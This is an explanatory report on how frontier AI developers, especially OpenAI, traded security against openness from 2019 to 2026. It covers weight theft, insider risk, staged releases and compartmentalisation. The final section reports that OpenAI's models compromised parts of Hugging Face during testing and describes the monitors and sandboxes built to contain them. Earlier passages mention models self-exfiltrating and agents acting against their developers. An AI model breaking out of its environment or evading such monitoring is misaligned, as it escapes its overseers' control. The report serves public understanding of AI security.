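# How frontier AI developers have balanced security against openness, 2019 to 2026

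## What do security and openness mean for an AI developer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Other people would like to take these companies' work or check their claims about their models. Security means keeping a developer's work from anyone it has not authorised to have it. Openness means letting outsiders read, use or test some of that work. A developer can decide separately how far to protect or share each kind of work, so it helps to distinguish the kinds before comparing companies.

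### What a developer can guard or share

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on this one file partly because it is so valuable. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word). Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets, because the file runs to terabytes and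 few people need to read all of it, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's architecture and leave with it. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained that once a model is stolen, its developer can no longer monitor how anyone uses the stolen copy, and a little further training removes its built-in refusals.

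Some developers release models with open weights, meaning that they post the weights for anyone to download, usually without the training data or the full training code. Such a release cannot be undone, and RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, calls them "algorithmic insights" and treats them as harder to protect than weights. They can be found in code, documents, on screens and in memory. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Much is at stake, because better methods halved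 the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with no chips, data or engineers would gain less from a stolen method than from a stolen model, but a well-equipped rival can use the method in every model it trains afterwards.

Training data falls somewhere in between. Developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from aggregators, so RAND regarded it as less exclusively under their control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify the method for choosing and cleaning the data separately, as an insight.

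A developer also makes some things partly for outsiders. A research paper may explain a method, which gives away an algorithmic secret. It may instead report a safety finding, such as the conditions under which a model deceives its users, which need not help a competitor build anything. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published around the model's release. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. An API is a paid online connection through which outsiders query a model without receiving its weights. Customers and critics can use it to test the model, and a competitor can use it to collect answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

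Disclosing information about a model and releasing its weights are separate choices. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then assessed the risk that AI agents working inside those companies would act against their developers' intentions. The public learned about models it could not use, and no company had to release weights. DeepSeek, by contrast, let anyone download its V3 model and published a technical report on it, but outsiders could not work out the full cost of developing the model from the figure in that report. The report put the final training run at $5.6 million, which DeepSeek said left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich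 and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware well above $500 million.

### Who might take it

In 2024, RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. The attackers fall roughly into outside hackers, insiders, rivals and states, and a defence that stops one may not stop another.

Prompt software updates, hardware keys for logging in, encrypted storage, and keeping stray copies of the weights off laptops provide most of the protection against ordinary hackers. These measures don't stop an employee who already has permission to open the file. Nevo gives the example of a company that trusts 50 people with full access to the weights and is 98% sure of each. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. This calculation assumes that each person's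 honesty is independent of the others' and that anyone who can read the weights can copy them. RAND proposes to separate reading from copying by having staff work through software that lets them run or study a model without copying it, and to give fewer people any deeper access. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

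Rivals can hire spies, and RAND groups industrial espionage with insider threats because the two cost about as much to defend against. Rivals can also, less conspicuously, recruit someone who knows the method or query the API like any other customer. Exit procedures and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) address recruitment, while limits on queries and on what the model reveals address API use. None of these measures is much use against a hacker.

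States can do all of this, and they can also bribe or extort staff, place a candidate in a job, tap communications, and tamper with equipment before it arrives. Defences against them include physical measures, such as isolated networks and hardware that caps how much data can leave, as well as vetting of staff and investors. RAND notes that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and that a company will find its weights much harder to protect if its own government's intelligence services are willing to act against it at home. This caveat affects any comparison across countries.

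The main defence for algorithmic secrets is compartmentalisation, or limiting each project's information to the staff cleared for it, so that someone who knows only part of a method cannot sell the whole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a scheme that begins with an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. Higher levels add documented compartments with codewords and separate NDAs, then encryption between compartments, and finally a rule that nobody works in two of the most sensitive ones. Compartmentalisation hinders research, since useful ideas often come from combining two projects. The experts whom RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong protection is costly, but disagreed about when the secrets justify it.

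### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* groups attackers by their staff, time and money, and defines a security level, from SL1 to SL5, for withstanding each group. These levels are now the common scale for discussing how well a developer protects its model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|---|
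| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider-threat programme |
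| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND's security levels cover insider threats only from SL3, although RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company that reports SL2 is therefore making no claim about protection against its own staff. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from SL3 measures being enough to stop everybody to no system being able to seriously hinder a top state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security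 agencies.

In a July 2026 sequel, RAND renamed the original levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and added five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for algorithmic secrets, matched to the same five attackers. A company can be at different levels on the two scales, for instance WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its algorithmic secrets.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for the highest security level. It was published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The draft protects research, training inputs and model outputs as well as weights. It also includes a threat missing from RAND's table, a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out, but leaves the specific defences against that to later versions. The acknowledgements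 include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, which suggests that rival companies share advice on security, though a note says that a listing does not imply endorsement.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the task force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, puts current best practice below SL5. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly SL3. This second figure is an outside estimate, and nobody outside is well placed to confirm it because, as RAND had already observed, companies hold security details they cannot responsibly publish.

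Developers set out which models need protections like these in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires, including security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had such a policy and that eleven of the policies covered the security of weights. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends level 2 for a model that gives a set amount of help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, provided that the whole field adopts level 4 together. Anthropic uses its own scale, and its ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against most attackers short of a state's targeted operations.

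### Four dimensions of a developer's posture

A developer's posture is the combination of choices it has made, at a given time, along four dimensions.

- **Internal access:** who inside the company may see weights, code and the details of each project.
- **Publication and release:** which papers, safety findings, system prompts and weight files go out, and how strict the publication review is, meaning the internal process that approves, delays or blocks a paper.
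- **Staff travel:** where employees may go. Governments can restrict this too, through exit approval, a requirement to obtain official permission before leaving the country.
- **Disclosure rules:** what staff may say outside, and what the law obliges the company to reveal.

The security measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list include need-to-know sharing and protection for whistleblowers at ISL2, and NDAs for each compartment at ISL3. ISL4 adds strict policies on international travel and reviews of publications and social media use. ISL5 adds further travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

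A company's motives for secrecy are hard to infer because the same rule can serve different purposes. A publication review can keep a training method from a foreign intelligence service or suppress an embarrassing result. An NDA can protect a trade secret or silence a critic. Outsiders can't distinguish these uses from the rule alone, so judging a company's motives depends largely on the quality of the evidence about how it applies the rule.

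### How far to trust the evidence

Evidence about developers comes in four main kinds, which differ in what a false statement would cost the person making it.

Laws and court filings rank highest as sources. A statute establishes what a company must do, but not whether it complies. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity if they describe and justify the redactions. Court filings need more care. A judgment records what a court decided, and an exhibit may be an authentic internal document, but a complaint presents one side's allegations, although lying in one is risky.

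Company documents, such as frameworks, system cards and published policies, come next. They are good evidence of what a company has committed to, but not of what it does day to day. SB 53 has made them somewhat stronger evidence, because it bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Outside checks also help. METR declared that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

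Executives and former employees who make statements under their own names put their reputations at stake, and readers know whom to question. Readers also learn what those people were willing to say in public. But executives have products to sell, and former staff may have grievances or NDAs that restrict what they can say.

Anonymous reporting is the weakest kind of evidence, because readers cannot judge how much the source saw or what the source wanted. It is stronger when several outlets confirm a story independently or when the company confirms part of it. It is also often the only evidence of what happens inside a company, such as who lost access to which project. The most revealing details therefore tend to come from the sources that are hardest to check, while the firmest evidence mostly concerns public duties.

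The absence of a known breach is even less reliable evidence than an anonymous source, because the company may have failed to notice one. RAND found that publicly known attacks are only a subset of those that happen, and that advanced intruders usually go undetected for years. The Californian law would not necessarily reveal a theft either. Under AGORA's text, the theft of model weights is in itself a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury.

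## How open were AI developers in 2019, and what changed by 2023?

In early 2019, AI researchers who published a paper about a new model normally shared the trained model as well. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the field as "usually extremely open" about this. Four years later, OpenAI launched GPT-4 without revealing its size, the sources of its training data or the computing power used to train it. The company had predicted part of this change in its charter.

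### OpenAI's 2018 charter

OpenAI wrote its charter in 2018, two years before it had a product to sell. The charter sets out principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. At the time, OpenAI published most of its research and considered this a public good. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce such publishing in future, and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

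In its charter, OpenAI did not give competition as a reason to publish less. It worried about a race that would leave no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. But it also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities and would need substantial resources. Both needs later gave it reasons to keep its methods from rivals.

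### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first applied the charter's warning to GPT-2, a language model that it trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, announced that the company would release a paper, some code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major research organisation was previously known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds.

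OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would limit who had such a model at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and looking for misuse between releases, while partners studied the unreleased versions.

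| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Feared misuse of the full model but expected others to be able to rebuild it |
| May | 355 million | Believed many groups could already train a comparable model; gave partners the two larger versions |
| August | 774 million | Had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
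| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected them.)

Research during those nine months suggested that GPT-2 could be misused. In August OpenAI reported a study by its partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist might. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy to work in practice.

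OpenAI nevertheless released the full model, partly because the last step up in size seemed to add little risk. Readers in another Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI had also seen online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases, and it admitted that it could not know of every threat. The lack of known misuse may mean that OpenAI had overestimated the danger or that the delay had helped, but nobody can tell which without a comparison. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI, assessing its own policy in a follow-up report, had concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating.

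The delay also depended on other people's restraint. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their text generator, GROVER, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its model. The independent researcher Connor Leahy replicated GPT-2 and announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Meanwhile, the chipmaker Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, and by November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. By then, some of the press was treating the affair as a joke, as in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

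A staged release also works only if the developer can keep the unreleased weights secure. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before it published the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### What the critics of 2019 said

CSET found that many machine-learning researchers saw the GPT-2 decision as a bid for publicity that made OpenAI's work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that it would slow research without making anyone safer in the long run. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, thought it too early to withhold any research at all. In a tweet that The Next Web reprinted, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, mocked the decision by asking whether people should stop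 having babies, since every new human might also spread fake news.

Hugh Zhang made a fuller case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that only strict control of materials and knowledge protects people from destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons. He considered photo editing a deceptive technology, and argued that society should publicise such technologies instead of hiding them, because a forged photograph loses most of its power once everybody knows how easy forgery is. Zhang added that other researchers would soon reproduce GPT-2 anyway, and that secrecy would stop them from verifying results and building on them. He was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date.

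Zhang was right about replication, but his comparison with photo editing is less convincing because OpenAI was worried about volume as well as believability. A forger has to make each picture, whereas a language model can write thousands of different messages at almost no cost. Readers still have to sort through those messages, even if they know a model can produce them. Some researchers defended OpenAI for similar reasons. Howard, a founder of the AI company fast.ai, told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing even if it had explained itself badly.

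In 2019, critics mainly accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 to get attention. OpenAI had no product to protect through secrecy, and it eventually released the model publicly.

### GPT-3: selling access instead of releasing weights

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the model's weights. On 11 June, it announced an API for approved customers.

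OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over an open release. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations other than large companies could have used the weights, but smaller businesses could afford an API. And the company could cut off customers who misused the models, which it could not do after an open release. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, and said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

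To some observers this looked like a reversal. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that OpenAI now wanted to sell the kind of technology it had once withheld for fear of misuse. The two positions are compatible, since OpenAI could supervise its paying customers, but controlling access was now how OpenAI made money as well as a safety measure.

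The argument about control later gained some support. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and argued that it could not have done this if the weights had been public. OpenAI mainly withheld the weights of its flagship language models, and continued to release those of some other models, such as the speech transcription model Whisper.

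### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, but its paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explained in detail how the company had built it. OpenAI stopped giving such details with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters | Not disclosed |
| Architecture | A Transformer, the standard design for language models, with 96 layers and 96 attention heads per layer | A "Transformer-style" model; no further details |
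| Training data | 300 billion tokens from five sources, with the share of each and the main filtering steps | Publicly available and licensed data; no list of sources or amounts |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster provided by Microsoft | Not disclosed |
| Computing used in training | A total, with the method of calculation | Not disclosed |
| Training method | Batch size, learning rate and other settings | Next-word prediction, then reinforcement learning from human feedback; no settings |
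| Weights | Not released | Not released |

The GPT-3 paper had gaps too. It describes two of the model's five data sources only as "internet-based books corpora", without identifying the books. But it also discloses an embarrassing mistake. A bug had left some test questions in the training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated the effect and marked the doubtful scores. For GPT-4, OpenAI again published a check for overlap between tests and training data, but outsiders knew far less about the training data itself.

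OpenAI explained the GPT-4 omissions in one sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say which reason applied to which omission. Competition could account for all of them, because a rival could use every item. The safety reason is harder to apply, because knowing how many layers GPT-4 has would not help anyone write better phishing emails. The danger would have to be that these details would help other, perhaps less careful, developers build equally powerful models, an argument OpenAI did not spell out. It said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

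OpenAI still published a good deal about safety. It released a system card, described tests by more than 50 outside experts, explained how it had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and gave away Evals, its software for testing models. OpenAI had foreseen roughly this division between what it would publish and what it would withhold in 2018.

The GPT-4 Technical Report also left out details of one of its main technical results. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models. It used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the computing used in training, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. The smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the prediction proved accurate. But OpenAI printed the formula without the values of a, b and c, and its graph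 showed computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see that the method worked, but could not use it themselves or work out how much computing GPT-4 had needed.

### Safety or competition?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, emphasised different reasons for the company's secrecy to different audiences. He told Fortune (2023) that it was primarily due to competition. In an interview with The Verge the same week (excerpted by Stephen Downes on downes.ca), he called OpenAI's earlier openness a mistake: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, it made no sense to give it away, and predicted that within a few years everyone would find this obvious. The leak of Meta's LLaMA model a few weeks earlier had already revived the debate over openness.

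Sutskever's comments at Stanford University, in a clip published that April, help reconcile the two explanations. According to the summary in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he accepted that open models keep power from concentrating among those who build AI, but thought it would be irresponsible to release the powerful models of the future. He also said that existing models were not yet that capable, although OpenAI had already closed its own. On this view, competition was the main reason for secrecy in 2023, while safety was mainly a reason for future secrecy.

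Critics concluded that OpenAI was using safety as a pretext for secrecy. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, complained on Twitter that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training set. On downes.ca, Downes argued that closing the model made "business sense" rather than "safety sense", and that outsiders could no longer tell whether the system was reliable or whether OpenAI had obtained its data legally. By then, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and held exclusive licences to its technology.

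The record does not show that safety was only a pretext. OpenAI wrote its safety reason into the charter before it had anything to sell. It withheld the full GPT-2 model at first for that reason, then released it after finding little sign of misuse. With GPT-3 and GPT-4, safety and profit were both reasons to keep the weights private, so it is impossible to tell from that decision alone which mattered more. The secrecy about GPT-4's training data fits the critics' account better, because it protected OpenAI from rivals while making the model harder for outsiders to check. Sutskever's statement to Fortune also supports their account, since he was a senior insider giving the less flattering reason under his own name.

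His prediction about open models did not come true within OpenAI. In January 2025, after DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025).

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, says he chose its name because he wanted the laboratory to publish all its research. He sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for $150 billion over the company's departure from its original mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

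## How did OpenAI tighten access to its research after the 2023 breach?

In early 2023, around the time OpenAI stopped publishing how it built its models, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology. The company told its staff that April. The public found out in July 2024 from a New York Times report, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. OpenAI has since put up many more barriers around its research. It built the early ones to stop thieves, but by August 2026 it was also building them to contain its own models.

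### What the hacker reached

Two anonymous people who knew about the incident told the Times that the hacker read an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The hacker therefore took algorithmic secrets, or at least hints of them, but not model weights. OpenAI's spokesperson and its head of security both commented for the article, and the Times printed no denial from either.

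Executives announced the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security. The company did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

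The first reason is ordinary for a company that has lost only its own secrets. The second is weaker, because OpenAI judged who the hacker was without help from the FBI, and a private individual can sell stolen secrets to anyone. If the executives were right about the hacker, the breach also suggests that the forum's defences were weak. RAND's two lowest security levels are meant to stop a single attacker, so a forum that one person could read was probably open to a foreign intelligence agency too. Even under SB 53, OpenAI would probably not have to report a similar breach today.

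Some employees worried about foreign governments. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He also said that OpenAI's security would not protect its most important secrets if foreign agents infiltrated the company.

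OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. She denied that raising those concerns had led to his departure. According to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024), OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, allegedly for leaking information to journalists. Matt Knight, the head of security, said OpenAI had begun investing in security years before it launched ChatGPT.

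The breach lends some support to Knight's side of this dispute, because the hacker never entered the systems that hold the models. But neither of the Times's sources said whether the hacker had tried, and Aschenbrenner was worried about states, which could try with far more people and money.

### How OpenAI guards its weights

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the controls the company says it already had to protect its research supercomputers. OpenAI published the post on 5 June 2024, a month before the Times story, and did not mention the breach. In May, its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) had proposed six further security measures for the industry.

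An OpenAI researcher who wants access to stored model weights has to pass several checks. Microsoft's login service verifies the researcher's identity and flags unusual logins. The researcher then applies through AccessManager, a program OpenAI built to send each request to the people entitled to decide on it. More than one person has to approve access to weights, and the permission expires after a set time unless someone renews it. To keep staff from defaulting to broad roles that grant more access than they need, OpenAI also connected GPT-4 to AccessManager to suggest a specific role for each request, and people check its suggestions.

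OpenAI restricts programs in much the same way. Kubernetes, the software that runs jobs across the supercomputers, limits each job to the permissions its role requires, and some riskier jobs run inside an extra layer of isolation. Programs can contact an outside address only if it is on OpenAI's approved list. This rule matters most against an insider, or an intruder who has already got in, because it limits where they could send a copy of the weights. OpenAI also had an outside security firm try to break into the research environment. The company said it had systems for detecting intruders but withheld the details.

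These controls would help with the insider problem that Nevo described, because expiring permissions reduce the number of people who could leak the weights at any one time. However, the post describes how OpenAI designed the controls, not how it applied them day to day. OpenAI wrote that its protections for weights "may include" the ones it listed, and that research sometimes required exceptions, which it offset with other controls.

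OpenAI gave a commercial reason for putting unreleased weights first, calling them "core intellectual property". It also said it wanted to protect algorithmic secrets, but most of the controls apply to files, programs and networks. The architecture was strongest around systems that the 2023 hacker had not entered, and most of its controls would do little to protect a forum where employees explain their work to one another.

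OpenAI also recruited people with experience in intelligence and defence work. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined its board and its new Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Dane Stuckey, formerly head of security at the data-analysis company Palantir, became chief information security officer.

### What the Financial Times reported in 2025

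In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had overhauled its security to protect itself from corporate espionage. Other outlets based their stories on the same article, so they do not independently confirm it.

OpenAI has been much vaguer on the record. In a 2025 statement on security for its OpenAI for Countries programme, it promised to keep investing in protection against physical threats, insiders and advanced hackers. It did not name most of the measures in the newspaper's list, one of which had already been public for a year.

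| Measure reported in July 2025 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Information tenting | Anonymous sources only |
| Offline systems | Anonymous sources for 2025; OpenAI described isolating some research work from the internet in 2026 |
| Internet access denied by default | On the record since June 2024 |
| Fingerprint entry | Anonymous sources; OpenAI confirmed only a general investment in physical security |
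| Stricter staff vetting | Anonymous sources; OpenAI confirmed only a general investment against insider threats |

Under OpenAI's reported system of **information tenting**, staff can see a project's information only if the company has "read them in", a phrase borrowed from intelligence agencies. The best-documented case is o1, a model that works through a problem in text before it answers, which OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), tenting separated teams' code, data and conversations. McKay explained in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

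Of all the measures, this one most directly addresses the weakness that the 2023 breach exposed. The outlets did not report whether OpenAI applied the same rule to its messaging systems. If it did, a hacker who got into one team's discussions would learn about only one project.

Tenting also caused trouble inside the company. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. An engineer who needed one component of a project apparently had to join the whole project or do without. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting separated even senior staff and slowed collaboration, the drawback that RAND's experts expected from compartmentalisation. OpenAI later seems to have divided access more narrowly. The person quoted by the Financial Times said that more people were getting access to what they needed and not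 to other things.

Accounts of OpenAI's **offline systems** differ. SiliconANGLE described parts of the company's infrastructure as air-gapped, meaning physically separate from outside networks. City AM reported that OpenAI developed sensitive projects such as o1 in offline environments. OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post that its research ran on Microsoft's cloud and that staff connected to it over a network, so it is unlikely that a whole frontier project was air-gapped. It is more plausible that only some machines were cut off.

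Denying internet access by default is different from keeping machines offline, though The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* treats them as one measure. Under this rule, a machine is connected to a network but can reach only approved destinations. OpenAI had already described the rule in June 2024, which makes the anonymous sources somewhat more credible but also means that at least one of the reported changes was not recent.

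OpenAI required fingerprint scans to enter certain areas of its offices and reportedly tightened security at its data centres too. These checks keep out strangers and employees without clearance, but they do not prevent theft by employees who have it.

**Staff vetting** is meant to deal with that employee. The outlets reported that it had become stricter, but not what OpenAI checks. As the Times explained in 2024, federal and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude people because of their nationality, and policy researchers warned that barring foreign talent from American projects could seriously slow those projects. Knight did not want to exclude foreigners anyway, saying the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to handle the risks.

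The newspaper attributed the crackdown to DeepSeek's release of a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI alleged that the model had improperly copied its own. A person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI told the newspaper that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident.

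The dates partly support OpenAI. McKay put the start of the changes in summer 2024, and tenting was in use during the development of o1 that year, so DeepSeek's release cannot have been the original reason for it. The measures also don't match the allegation, because fingerprint scanners and compartments cannot stop distillation through the API. They would help against spies and disloyal staff, and US officials warned technology start-ups in 2024 that foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data. DeepSeek may well have made OpenAI move faster, as the anonymous sources said, but the warnings better explain the choice of measures.

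### Containing the models themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI projects, during testing. In response, OpenAI temporarily stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

A second warning came from tests of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model that was not involved in the incident. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out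 that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Meanwhile, its engineers were rebuilding the research environment:

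- Programs that run code written by a model now have to run in more strongly isolated "sandboxes".
- Riskier work has more barriers between it and the internet, so that breaking into one program or service is not enough to get out.
- OpenAI removed shared services that an attacker could exploit and cut back permissions that had stayed open permanently.

OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI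 admitted that its previous monitoring had not covered every run, in training or elsewhere, in which models used tools.

OpenAI said the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, but estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

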